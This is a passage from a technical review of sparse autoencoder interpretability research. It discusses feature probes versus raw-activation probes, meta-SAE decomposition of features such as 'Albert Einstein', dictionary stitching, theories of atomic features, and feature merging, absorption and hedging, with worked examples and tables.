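Klotz and colleagues suggest that the attributes "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat" may share a feature for yellow, with other features supplying the body part. This would clearly fit the compositional reading. But their method counts a group as active when any one of its features is active, so a group made of "yellow" and "crown" would also match a bird with a yellow belly and a black crown.

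In one example, the features chosen for "orange upperparts" captured the colour but not the body part. Three of the four images that activated them most strongly had a negative label because the birds were orange underneath.

### Sparse probes on language models

Karvonen and colleagues found that sparse probes on dictionary features clearly outperformed probes on the same number of raw values from the activation vector. The raw-value probes had an accuracy of 0.65 in the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. They are a weak baseline because individual values seldom correspond to concepts. The scores for different dictionaries were noisy and close together, so the test gave little evidence about which kind of dictionary was better.

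Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used a much stronger baseline, a probe that reads the whole activation vector. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a place in New York City is in Manhattan or whether a headline appeared on a front page. For each task, they trained probes on activations from Gemma 2 9B at the last token of the text. The main feature probes read either 16 or 128 features.

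AUC rose with the number of features the probes used and with L0, but dictionary size made little difference. If missing dedicated features were the main obstacle, a larger dictionary should have helped more. But many of the tasks concern common concepts, which even a small dictionary may cover, so the result may not hold for a concept as rare as Bexley.

The feature probes beat the baseline on only 2.2% of the datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues then tested whether feature probes would help as an additional option. For each of the 113 tasks, they chose the method that did best on validation data, which was a feature probe on 14 tasks. Adding this option slightly lowered average performance on the test data. Feature probes also brought no average improvement when training examples were scarce, when one answer was much more common than the other, or when some labels were wrong.

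Anthropic had earlier found a slight advantage for feature probes on a single dataset, using each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues applied this method to 60 datasets, feature probes won 19.6% of the time against a baseline that used only the last token. That fell to 8.7% when the baseline could also use the whole text. In a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team describes its results as substantially more negative than those it had posted a few months before.

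Feature probes often did worse than the baseline on unfamiliar kinds of text. One feature identified the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the sentences. The feature didn't fire on the French phrase at all. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar failure in detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those in the training data. Linear probes on the raw activations did better than dictionary features. Partly because of this, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

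A feature probe can perform worse than a probe on x because the dictionary has lost the information or because extracting it takes more than k features. A probe on the reconstruction x̂ would help distinguish these explanations. If it did as well as the probe on x, the gap would come from reading only a few features. If it did much worse, the missing information would probably be in the reconstruction error.

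More features don't always produce a better classifier. One of the 113 tasks used CoLA, a dataset of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. The majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of its labels. On those disputed sentences, a single feature for ungrammatical text agreed with the majority most often, followed by a 128-feature probe and then the baseline on raw activations. All three classifiers learned from the original labels, and the more flexible ones were better able to learn the labels' errors.

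A few features can identify a concept without containing everything the dictionary represents about it. Karvonen and colleagues test for this with a classifier that is meant to recognise professions but has learned to rely on gender. They set a limited number of gender-related features to zero and check whether the classifier gets better at recognising professions. If much of the information about gender lies in other features, the classifier can keep using it. For most types of dictionary, removing the same number of features worked less well as the dictionary grew, which suggests that larger dictionaries spread such information over more features.

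### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept that dictionaries have often done badly at detecting concepts a researcher has chosen in advance. They point out that a reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, so a probe that uses the original has an advantage. They also cite an evaluation by Wu and colleagues (2025) on 500 concepts, in which four simpler methods, including just asking a language model whether the concept was present, beat dictionary features at detection.

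Some researchers think dictionaries are more useful for discovering concepts that nobody thought to look for than for detecting known ones. For example, to learn what makes people click on headlines, a researcher can train a dictionary on headlines and select the features that best predict clicks. A language model then describes what those features respond to. The researcher can label the headlines for each described concept and check whether it predicts clicks. Any examples the feature missed no longer matter at that stage, whereas every miss lowers the score in a detection task.

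Peng and colleagues mention some recent positive results from using dictionaries on known concepts. But their argument gives little reason to expect a few broad features to beat an ordinary probe at finding Bexley, because that search starts from a known concept. They also value features for being precise. In one study they discuss, a "rabbit" feature was active before a model wrote a line of verse ending in "rabbit", which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. A feature for animals in general would have made that planning much harder to detect.

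A conjunction can still reveal a group that neither of its features singles out. In Gemma 2 2B, Zhang and colleagues found a feature for forms of the word "add" and another for verbs to do with sorting. Both were active on "add", "insert" and "delete". The rule for this group had an F1 of 0.94.

### Matches by chance

With enough features to choose from, some combination will match the examples of almost any concept by chance. Suppose a dictionary has 16,000 features that each fire at random on half of all texts, and we have ten texts with a concept and ten without. The chance that a given feature matches all 20 labels is about one in a million, so we should expect about 0.015 perfect matches among the single features. The chance that a given pair of features fires together on exactly the ten texts with the concept is (1/4)¹⁰ × (3/4)¹⁰, or about one in 19 million. But there are 128 million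 pairs, so we should expect about seven perfect matches among them.

Testing on new examples would expose most of these matches, but not a shortcut that works in both the training and test data. Kantamneni and colleagues found that one feature could distinguish ChatGPT's writing from people's with an AUC of 0.82. The feature mainly fired on full stops and other punctuation, and the ChatGPT texts in the dataset were more likely to end in a full stop. Another feature identified headlines from the Obama administration with an AUC of 0.78, although it responded to strings of numbers.

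Klotz and colleagues looked for false matches by changing a single attribute in a photograph, such as giving a plain-breasted bird a spotted breast, and checking whether the chosen features switched on or off as they should. Among TopK dictionaries trained on one of the image models, larger ones generally matched the bird attributes better, but beyond a certain size their features responded much less reliably to the edits. Better matching scores therefore didn't always mean that the features tracked the attributes.

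Passing such a test would still not show that the model composes the concept. A probe for Bexley, like Olah's probe for "red", may combine features that the model's later layers never combine.

### Labels and weak activations

Labels usually describe a feature's strongest activations. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 forum post, points out that this can be misleading. From a graph in the paper by Templeton and colleagues, its author estimates that the label "Golden Gate Bridge" fits fewer than 10% of that feature's activations. One commenter replied that strong activations should count for more, because removing weak ones has less effect on the model's predictions.

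Weak activations matter for conjunctions because a feature usually counts as active whenever its activation is above zero. Two features may therefore both be active on a token that neither label describes. In the comments on the post, its author suggests ignoring activations below about half of a feature's maximum. The labels would then fit better, but each feature would miss more examples, and a conjunction would miss every example that any of its features missed.

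A label can also be wrong even when the feature identifies a concept accurately. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Anyone searching the labels for Italy would have missed it. The conjunction of "add" and sorting verbs shows a related problem. Taken literally, its labels would select only forms of "add" that are also sorting verbs, which excludes "insert" and "delete". But both features are active on those words, so the feature labelled "forms of add" must respond to something broader.

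The forum post proposes giving a language model the labels of the strongest features on a token, such as "Albert Einstein" and "Canada", and asking it to guess the token or the topic. A wrong guess could mean the labels are inaccurate or the features don't specify the topic. A probe fitted to the same features' activation values would help distinguish these cases, because it doesn't depend on the labels.

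## Are specific features themselves made of broader ones?

When a dictionary does have an Einstein feature, that feature's decoder direction may be close to a sum of the directions for broader features such as "scientist" and "German". If it is, a smaller dictionary without an Einstein feature might still represent him through the broader ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this on dictionaries for the language model GPT-2 Small in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They also found features that a smaller dictionary could not replace.

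### A dictionary of decoder directions

Leask and colleagues started with a dictionary of 49,152 features for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. Each decoder direction is a list of 768 numbers. They trained a second sparse autoencoder, called a meta-SAE, on these 49,152 lists. The meta-SAE never receives text or activations from the language model. It approximates the decoder direction dᵢ of feature i as

dᵢ ≈ b′ + Σⱼ gᵢⱼ qⱼ

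Here b′ is a constant vector, qⱼ is the direction of meta-feature j, and gᵢⱼ ≥ 0 is the amount of that meta-feature in feature i.

The meta-SAE had only 2,304 meta-features and used about four of them per decoder direction, so it had to learn directions that many features share. Each meta-feature was part of about 85 features on average. Training a meta-SAE gives every decoder direction equal weight, however rarely its feature fires, whereas training an ordinary SAE gives the most weight to whatever is common in text.

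To interpret the meta-features, the team first had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, describe each ordinary feature from texts on which it fires. For each meta-feature, they then gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions and example texts of the features that contain it, and had the model describe what those features have in common.

The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance of the decoder directions, far more than we would expect if the directions were random. By a rough calculation, the best four of 2,304 random directions would recover only about 5% of a random vector's squared length in 768 dimensions. Real decoder directions are not spread evenly through the space, so a fair baseline would be higher, but the features clearly share structure.

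The broader features don't account for the other 45% of the variance, which may contain what makes each feature specific, as the small remainders did in the invented example of Bexley and Havering.

### Einstein, rugby and Android

The paper gives three examples of features and their parts.

| Feature | Meta-features |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | scientists and their work; celebrated people; outer space; things German; electricity; an initial capital E |
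| Rugby | playing sport; an initial R; Ireland; leagues in sport; actions in general |
| Android | phones; operating systems; cities in California |

Most parts of the Einstein feature describe him, but the last, the capital E, concerns the spelling of his name. It may also be the most useful part for telling him apart from other people. For example, science, fame and Germany fit Max Planck just as well, and only the capital E clearly rules him out.

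Ireland is a reasonable association for rugby, but it doesn't define the sport, which many other countries play. Californian cities are a less obvious part of Android, but Google, which develops it, has its headquarters in Mountain View. All three of Android's parts also fit iOS, the iPhone's operating system, because Apple is in California too. The amounts gᵢⱼ or the remainder might differ between Android and iOS, but the descriptions alone don't distinguish the two.

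A meta-SAE breaks up the vector that a single feature adds, so these lists of parts are not conjunctions of active features. When the Einstein feature fires, a separate feature for German things may be inactive, because the Einstein direction already supplies some of what that feature would add.

### Guessing a feature from its parts

Leask and colleagues also tested a random sample of 1,000 features. For each, they gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of the feature's parts and asked which of five feature descriptions fitted them best. It chose correctly 73% of the time, against 20% for random guessing.

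The test is fairly easy because the four wrong options were random features from the dictionary. If the meta-features were used equally often, a random feature would have about a 0.17% chance of containing any given one, and in about 97% of questions none of the wrong options would share a meta-feature with the right answer. A single relevant meta-feature could then be enough to identify the answer. For example, "operating systems" alone would usually distinguish Android from four random features.

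The result therefore shows that the parts are usually relevant to the feature, but not that they identify it when taken together. Using features for Planck, Heisenberg and Edison as the wrong options would better test whether the parts specify Einstein.

The descriptions are also slightly circular, because GPT-4o-mini described each meta-feature using all the features that contain it, including the one in question. A typical description draws on 85 features, so this should usually have little effect, but it could matter for a meta-feature that only a few features contain.

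### Parts in a smaller dictionary

It matters for the compositional reading whether a smaller dictionary has these parts. Leask and colleagues compared the 2,304 meta-features with an ordinary dictionary of 3,072 features, trained directly on GPT-2's activations. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Meta-features generally had a close match among the ordinary features.

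The team then replaced each meta-feature's direction with the most similar direction from an ordinary dictionary of similar size and retrained the meta-SAE's encoder. Its reconstruction became only slightly worse. A small dictionary therefore learns directions similar to "scientist" and "German" from the model's activations, which means such directions are not just products of the second round of training.

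On average, a few directions from a small dictionary can rebuild about half of a specific feature's direction, which is the paper's best evidence that broad features can partly replace a specific one. But the retrained encoder gets the Einstein direction as its input, and that direction is only available because the larger dictionary found it. For the broad features to replace the specific one, the small dictionary's own encoder would have to activate the right ones when the model reads "Einstein", and this experiment doesn't check whether it does. A more direct test would be to run the small dictionary on sentences about Einstein and record which features activate.

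### What a smaller dictionary misses

Some features of a larger dictionary have no good substitute in a smaller one. To find them, Leask and colleagues used SAE stitching, a method that moves features from one dictionary into another and measures the effect on reconstruction error. An earlier post, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (Bussmann and Leask, 2024), describes the method and gives more detailed counts.

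The first step is to compare each feature's decoder direction in the larger dictionary with every direction in the smaller one. A feature counts as novel if its highest cosine similarity is at most 0.7. Otherwise it is a reconstruction feature, which mostly repeats information the smaller dictionary already has. Novel features can be added to the smaller dictionary, but reconstruction features have to replace their counterparts, because adding them would represent the same information twice.

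Bussmann and Leask took each feature from a GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 features, added it on its own to a dictionary of 768, and recorded whether the reconstruction error fell. It fell for 657 features, which they called novel, and did not fall for the other 879, which they called reconstruction features.

| Type of feature | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction | 281 | 598 |

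A little algebra shows what a fall in error means. Let e be the smaller dictionary's error vector on some token, and suppose that the new feature adds f times a direction d of length 1. The squared error becomes

‖e − f d‖² = ‖e‖² − 2f(e · d) + f²

This is lower than ‖e‖² only if e · d is greater than f/2, so the feature helps if more than half of what it adds was missing from the old reconstruction. The 628 novel features that lowered the error mostly added information that the smaller dictionary's active features had together missed.

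One novel feature fires on the phrase "make sure". Its closest matches in the smaller dictionary have cosine similarities of only about 0.3. If the three closest were at right angles, they could together rebuild about 27% of its squared length. Leask and colleagues measured the reconstruction error of both dictionaries on tokens where this feature was active and where it wasn't.

| Dictionary | Error when "make sure" is inactive | Error when it is active | Increase |
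|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 features | 2.225 | 2.518 | 0.293 |
| 768 features | 2.703 | 3.292 | 0.589 |

Both dictionaries do worse on "make sure", but the smaller one's error rises twice as much. The average over all 657 novel features shows a similar pattern.

The smaller dictionary may have enough directions to represent "make sure". GPT-2 Small's activations have 768 dimensions, so 768 suitable directions could in principle rebuild any activation. But only about 35 of the dictionary's features are active on an average token, and none can have a negative activation value. A combination that represents "make sure" might need too many features, or negative amounts of some.

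Adding all 657 novel features to the smaller dictionary lowered its error by almost 10%, about half of the gap between the two dictionaries. But the resulting stitched dictionary also has more active features per token (a higher L0), which lowers error by itself. A commenter on the post made the same point about stitched dictionaries in general and advised judging error and L0 together.

Random differences between training runs are unlikely to explain so many novel features. When Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same size, 94% of features had a match above 0.7, compared with 57% when the size doubled from 768 to 1,536. The share of novel features also varies between pairs of dictionary sizes. It is 43% for this pair, but Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, summarise the result as one in three when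 a dictionary doubles in size.

The two groups are less distinct than their names suggest. Bussmann and Leask chose the 0.7 threshold somewhat arbitrarily, and Leask and colleagues found that 0.4 worked better for two dictionaries of a larger model, Gemma 2 2B. Cosine similarity also compares a feature with only one other feature at a time. An equal mixture of n directions at right angles has a cosine similarity of 1/√n with each of them, which is 0.58 for three directions and 0.41 for six. A feature made entirely of six broad ones would therefore count as novel at the 0.7 threshold. The error measurements show that most of the 657 are not such mixtures, but the label "novel" alone is not enough to rule this out.

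### Which missing concepts broad features can cover

A few broad features can represent a concept that has no feature of its own if they supply most of its direction and what they leave out isn't needed to tell it apart from similar concepts. The concept of Einstein may partly meet the first condition. The published tests don't show that it meets the second, and the Android example suggests that some concepts don't meet it.

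Broad features can't cover a concept like "make sure", at least in the dictionary of 768 features. Most of what a dedicated feature would add stays in the reconstruction error, so no rule based only on the reconstruction x̂ can use it. A concept missing from this dictionary may still be easy to assemble from the features in a dictionary of 100,000.

The London boroughs without a feature could belong to either group, and stitching could help show which. If someone found a Bexley feature in another dictionary for the same layer, they could add it to the dictionary that lacks one and measure how the reconstruction error changes on sentences about Bexley. If the error fell a lot, that would mean the existing features had missed most of what the Bexley feature adds. If it rose, that would mean they already supplied most of it, though perhaps not the part that separates Bexley from Havering.

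### What "atomic" could mean

Leask and colleagues present their results as evidence against the hope, shared by many researchers, that a sparse autoencoder with a large enough dictionary would find a canonical set of features. They call a set canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is left out) and atomic (no feature can be divided into smaller components). Their stitching experiments suggest that small dictionaries are incomplete, and their meta-SAE experiments suggest that the features of large ones are not atomic. A feature can have one clear meaning without being atomic. For example, a "red square" feature would not be atomic if the model represented colour and shape separately.

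But being able to split a feature into parts is weak evidence that it is made of broader features, because any vector is the sum of other vectors. Whether a feature splits depends on which parts we allow and how many. The meta-features might themselves split further.

A feature from a smaller dictionary can also be a combination of features from a larger one, the reverse of the Einstein case. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) took a feature that fires on various uses of "transform" from a dictionary of 4,096 features. They wrote its direction as a combination of five features from a dictionary of 131,072, including ones for electrical transformers, the Transformers films and toys, and the general idea of change. So writing a feature as a combination of a few others doesn't by itself establish which features are basic.

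### Training features that are harder to break up

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, treats decomposability as something to reduce during training. He defines an atomic feature as one that represents a single coherent concept from a single region of the model's representation space. His method trains an ordinary dictionary and a meta-SAE together, and adds a penalty to the dictionary's loss for each feature that the meta-SAE rebuilds well:

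pᵢ = exp(−‖dᵢ − d̂ᵢ‖² / σ²)

Here d̂ᵢ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of dᵢ, and σ² controls how quickly the penalty falls as the reconstruction gets worse. A perfect reconstruction gives the maximum penalty of 1.

On GPT-2 Large, with 20,480 features and 1,800 meta-features, the best setting reduced the average correlation between feature activations by 7.5%. A language model using the features' descriptions also became slightly better at telling real examples from altered ones, with its score rising from 0.230 to 0.248, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But reconstruction error rose by 9.3%, and next-word predictions were slightly worse when the reconstruction replaced the model's activations.

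The gain in interpretability was real but small. The new version of a feature scored higher in only 51.6% of matched pairs. In one example, the method split a feature for the word "too" into one for "excessively" and one for "also". These replacements have narrower meanings, but their descriptions did not predict real examples better, scoring 0.681 and 0.174 compared with 0.727 for the original.

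The strongest penalty made features fire together more and raised the reconstruction error by 13–20%. Levinson suggests that it forced directions apart even where their overlap reflected real structure in the data. If so, some of the shared structure a meta-SAE finds among features is worth keeping. He also says that an Einstein feature may be worth a place in the dictionary, even if it has parts.

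Levinson's follow-up doesn't repeat the Einstein decomposition or the multiple-choice test, so it isn't a replication. Its results on a larger model, Gemma 2 9B, come mostly from dictionaries that had not finished training. Bussmann and colleagues also build on the meta-SAE findings, but two of them, Bussmann and Nanda, co-wrote the original paper.

### A theory that makes predictions

Peng and colleagues define atoms through the whole collection of a model's representations instead of one direction at a time. They assume that each representation is a sum

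f(x) = Σᵢ zᵢ(x) aᵢ

with M atoms in total and at most K of them active on any input. The vector aᵢ is the direction of atom i, and zᵢ(x) is its activation value, which is zero or positive. They also require that small sets of directions stay distinct enough for the activation values to be worked out from the sum.

Under these assumptions, the atoms are provably unique if every set of K atoms occurs together in sufficiently varied amounts. No other dictionary of M features can then describe every representation exactly using K or fewer features at a time. A dictionary with fewer than M features would need at least 2K of them on some input.

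The amounts must vary because a "red square" feature always adds its red and square parts in the same proportion. It can replace separate red and square features if that proportion is the same in every input, but not if some inputs are strongly red and only slightly square. By this definition, a feature is a compound if the model varies its parts independently.

Einstein doesn't fit the theorem's conditions, because texts about him are always about a scientist. Peng and colleagues treat such cases separately, with a broad parent feature that is active whenever a more specific child feature is. They show that we can then move some of the parent's direction into or out of the child without changing the total. Suppose that "scientist" has direction s and activates at 4, and "Einstein" has direction v and activates at 2. Then

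4s + 2v = 5s + 2(v − 0.5s)

On the right, "scientist" activates at 5, and the Einstein direction contains less of s. The two versions give the same representation, and each feature is active on the same inputs in both.

This makes meta-SAE results harder to interpret. If a "scientist" feature is active whenever "Einstein" is, the amount of "scientist" in the Einstein direction depends partly on which of these equivalent versions training happens to find. So an Einstein direction with a large scientist part could still belong to a separate Einstein atom.

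The theory also predicts that a dictionary of limited size, with a suitable number of active features, will recover the most common atoms first and keep them as it grows. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features.

The first prediction is that many features of a small dictionary will reappear in every larger one. In the 4,096-feature dictionaries, 73% of the directions for one model and 69% for the other had a match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in all five larger dictionaries.

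Dictionaries trained on different texts should also share the atoms that are common in both. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across such pairs. The match rate was at most 15%, and usually close to zero, for principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation.

Finally, a large enough dictionary should have both broad features and the specific ones that belong to them. The team tested this with word beginnings, places and species, and found that the two largest dictionaries best matched every level of these hierarchies. For example, one model's largest dictionary had features for music, jazz and John Coltrane. A dictionary can therefore have a dedicated feature for Coltrane and still keep the broad features that would help specify him.

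These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that larger dictionaries only split the same concepts more finely, but they are weaker evidence that the recurring features are atoms. Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.7 share only about half their squared length, and similar training methods could produce the same convenient compounds. When Peng and colleagues decomposed the "transform" feature, they used the features of their largest dictionary as stand-ins for atoms, without independent proof that those features can't be divided.

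If the frequency of the ith most common atom falls as 1/i², the number of atoms the proof guarantees a dictionary will recover grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size. Simulations recovered a much larger share.

In dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found that features for San Francisco landmarks such as Alcatraz and the Presidio have directions close to that of the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Peng and colleagues think that these features share a part for the area itself, which has no feature of its own because the dictionaries allow too few features to be active at once. They predict that a dictionary of the same size with a weaker sparsity penalty would have one feature for the area and landmark features that overlap much less. In one of their own models, the median cosine similarity between the directions of features for words beginning with "a"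 fell from 0.144 in a dictionary of about 33,000 features to 0.008 in one of 131,072. Nobody has yet reported the same test on Claude, and Peng and colleagues say that their predictions still need testing on the activations inside language models.

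## Why does training merge parts into one feature, or switch the broad feature off?

Peng and colleagues attribute the overlapping landmark features to a limit that every sparse autoencoder trains under in some form. This limit causes two problems for the compositional reading. Training may merge "red" and "square" into one feature even when the model represents them separately, and it may stop a broad feature from firing on some of the cases its label covers.

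### What merging saves

Suppose every input is a coloured shape, with three possible colours and three possible shapes, and the model's activation is the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction. A dictionary with one feature for each colour and one for each shape has six features and needs two active per input, while a dictionary with one feature for each combination of colour and shape has nine and needs only one active.

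The nine merged features also have a lower L1 cost, which is the sum of the activation values. Let c and s be the colour and shape directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The two separate features each activate at 1, so they cost 2. The merged feature has the direction (c + s)/√2, which also has length 1, and it rebuilds the input by activating at √2:

√2 · (c + s)/√2 = c + s

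The merged feature gives an equally good reconstruction with a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. Merging reduces the penalty at any angle between c and s, unless they point the same way. This is because Templeton and colleagues penalized each feature by the length of the vector it adds, and the length of c + s is less than the lengths of c and s added together.

Merging takes more features, however, and the number grows quickly. The table shows the options for four attributes with ten values each.

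| Arrangement | Features | Active per input | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature per value | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| Attributes merged two by two | 200 | 2 | 2.83 |
| One feature per complete combination | 10,000 | 1 | 2 |

Merging every combination of parts into its own feature would leave little room for anything else in a dictionary of 16,000 features. The size of the dictionary therefore limits merging, and the combinations most worth merging are the ones that occur often.

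Michaud and colleagues' simple model of the loss shows how often. Suppose a dictionary already has features for two parts, which occur together on a fraction p of tokens, and has room for one more feature. Merging the pair saves λ(2 − √2)p. Giving the feature to a missing concept that occurs on a fraction q of tokens saves (1 − λ)q. Merging wins if

λ(2 − √2)p > (1 − λ)q

With λ = 0.1, the pair has to be about 15 times as common as the missing concept. Many pairs are that much more common than Bexley, so a dictionary could gain merged features for them while Bexley still has no feature of its own.

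*Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* (Till, 2024) makes this argument without the numbers. Till imagines a model with two common features that often occur together and a third that is rare. A dictionary with three features might use one for each common feature alone and one for both together, leaving none for the rare feature. Adding a fourth might not help, because training could use it for the common pair in a different proportion.

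Till also offers another explanation of feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues' small dictionary had a feature for the word "the" in mathematical prose, while their larger one had features for "the" in particular branches of mathematics. They suggested that the model's own features might be narrower still. Till suggests the model may instead have separate features for "the", for mathematics and for topology, and that the larger dictionary has room for more of their combinations. Till proposes checking whether the direction for "the in mathematical prose" is close to the sum of the directions for its parts. As with Einstein's meta-features, a match wouldn't settle which features are basic.

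### Toy models with known parts

Nobody knows the true parts of a language model's activations, so researchers have tested this argument on small artificial models. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a test with four properties in two pairs, like two colours and two shapes. Each input had one property from each pair. A small network compressed the four numbers into two, storing the colours in opposite directions along one axis and the shapes in opposite directions along another. The team then trained sparse autoencoders on the compressed activations. Features for single properties would lie along the axes, and merged features would lie along the diagonals.

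In the first dataset, the colour and shape on a given input were always equally strong. The dictionaries mostly learned the diagonals. Of the five trained at one setting, only one had any feature for an intended property.

Commenters objected that the intended features were not the true ones in this dataset. When the features have equal strengths, every activation lies on a diagonal, and nothing in the dictionary's training data distinguishes the original axes. One commenter calculated that for inputs of strength A, features along the axes need a total activation of 2A, while features along the diagonals need √2A. Anders agreed, accepted that the dictionary had not really learned "composed features", and wished the post had started with the second dataset.

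In that dataset the two strengths varied independently, and the dictionaries learned the diagonals even more consistently. Points spread evenly over a square vary equally in every direction, so the commenter's explanation, that the diagonals are the main directions of variation here too, can't be right. But the L1 penalty is still slightly lower when the features lie along the diagonals. The table gives the average penalty for a perfect reconstruction when strengths are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

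| Inputs | Features along the axes | Features along the diagonals |
|---|---|---|
| Both properties, equal strengths | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Both properties, independent strengths | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| A single property on 75% of inputs | 0.63 | 0.77 |

The bottom row shows a third dataset, in which three-quarters of the inputs had only a colour or only a shape. The intended features now have the lower sparsity penalty, as they would whenever more than about 22% of inputs had a single property. The dictionaries found them more often, but not reliably, and the sparsity penalty doesn't explain these failures. In a comment on the post, Till noted that many of the dictionaries had not reached the solution with the lowest training loss, and suggested that training might get stuck because there were so few dimensions. Anders replied that larger dictionaries seemed to get stuck less in preliminary tests.

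Merging also requires unusually few features in this setup, because two colours and two shapes form only four combinations. With more colours and shapes, combinations would far outnumber parts, and Anders and colleagues expect that dictionaries would then learn features for the parts.

However, a dictionary with more features than it needs can merge unrelated parts. *Broken Latents* (2024), a post on toy models, describes a dictionary of eight features trained on four properties. The properties occurred independently, each on 20% of inputs. The dictionary had a feature for each property, but also one for two of them together, which fired in place of the two separate features.

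### Feature absorption

Sometimes a dictionary has both a broad feature and a more specific one, but the specific feature replaces the broad one on some inputs. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) calls this feature absorption and illustrates it with spelling. Because the word "short" always starts with S, a dictionary can add the "starts with S" direction to its "short" feature and leave the "starts with S" feature off whenever "short" appears.

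Let u be the direction for "starts with S" and v the direction for "short". Both have length 1, and they are at right angles. The number δ measures the degree of absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for complete.

| Feature | Encoder vector | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with S | u − δv | u |
| Short | v | v + δu |

On the word "short", the activation is u + v. The broad feature activates at 1 − δ and the specific one at 1, which gives

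(1 − δ)u + (v + δu) = u + v

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the total activation is 2 − δ, so training pushes δ towards 1. The proof by Chanin and colleagues doesn't multiply activations by the lengths of the decoder directions. If we do, the sparsity penalty is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which still falls steadily from 2 to √2 as δ rises from 0 to 1. Complete absorption therefore reduces the penalty as much as merging two parts does.

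Trained toy dictionaries behaved as the proof predicts. The training data had four properties at right angles, one present on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When they occurred independently, a dictionary of four features recovered them perfectly. When one of the rarer properties occurred only alongside the common one, the common property's feature switched off whenever that rarer property was present.

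Absorption was only partial when the strength of the common property varied. When the rarer property was also present, the common property's feature fired at 0.22 if the common property had a strength of 1, and didn't fire if it had a strength of 0.75. Absorption can also happen when the rarer property sometimes occurs without the common one. When 5% of the rarer property's occurrences were like this, the common property's feature fired at 1 when the common property was alone and at 0.67 when both were present.

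To look for absorption in a real model, the team asked Gemma 2 2B for the first letters of words. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the model's activations at the word and found the dictionary feature most similar to the probe. No dictionary feature classified the words as well as the probes. First-letter features tended to have high precision but low recall in dictionaries with a low L0, and the reverse in dictionaries with a high L0.

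In one dictionary of about 16,000 features, a feature for words that start with S had an F1 of 0.81, but it didn't fire on "short". A feature for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main feature's. But it fired about five times as strongly as the main feature did on other words, so it added about as much of the S direction as the main feature did on those words.

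The model also relied on this information to spell the word. Setting the "short" feature to zero lowered the model's preference for the letter S far more than removing any other feature did. When the researchers first took the S direction out of the "short" feature, removing what was left had no significant effect.

They then counted such cases across hundreds of dictionaries. A case qualified if the probe detected the letter, every main feature for that letter was inactive, and a single other feature pointed partly in the probe's direction and had by far the largest effect on the answer. Every dictionary they tested had some absorption, and the rate was higher in larger dictionaries and in those with a lower L0. The count probably misses many cases, because it excludes words where several features share the absorbed information or the main feature still fires weakly.

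Ordinary feature splitting is easier to handle than absorption. One dictionary had separate features for words that start with a capital L and a lowercase l, and a rule that accepts either feature identifies all words that start with L. After absorption, a rule for "starts with S" might need a long list of features for individual words.

### What absorption does to a conjunction

In the Lisbon example, the rule required both "capital city" and "Portugal" to be active. If the dictionary has a Lisbon feature that absorbed both, the two broad features could be inactive on Lisbon, and the rule would fail to identify it. With partial absorption, they might still fire weakly. The rule would then work if it accepted any activation above zero, but not if it ignored weak activations to avoid errors.

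Absorption weakens the compositional reading less than it might seem to, because that reading is about concepts without a feature of their own. About 19 London boroughs have their own features. If those features had completely absorbed a broad feature for London boroughs, the broad feature would fire only on the other 13. When it fired, it would narrow the possibilities from 32 boroughs to 13, but it still couldn't distinguish Bexley from Havering.

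But the "London" feature fires on Bexley only if no other specific feature takes its place. A feature for south-east London, for example, could absorb "London" and stop it from firing on Bexley. Absorption also makes conjunctions hard to validate. A researcher who tested the rule on well-known boroughs would be using the cases most likely to have their own features, and might reject a rule that works on the rest.

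Rules that require a feature to be inactive can fail in the opposite way. The rule for New York City excluded Buffalo because a Great Lakes feature should be active there. If a Buffalo feature absorbed "Great Lakes" but left the other two broad features active, the rule would accept Buffalo.

### Feature hedging

Absorption requires one feature for the broad concept and another for the specific one. When a dictionary has room for only one of them, the feature for that concept also picks up some of the other, because this lowers the reconstruction error. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this hedging.

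They show this with a one-feature dictionary and two properties at right angles to each other. The more common property occurred on 25% of inputs, and they varied how the other property related to it.

| How the second property occurs | What the feature represents |
|---|---|
| Independently of the first | The first property only |
| Only when the first is present | The first, plus about a quarter as much of the second |
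| More often when the first is present | The first plus some of the second, unless the sparsity penalty is high |
| Less often when the first is present | The first minus some of the second |

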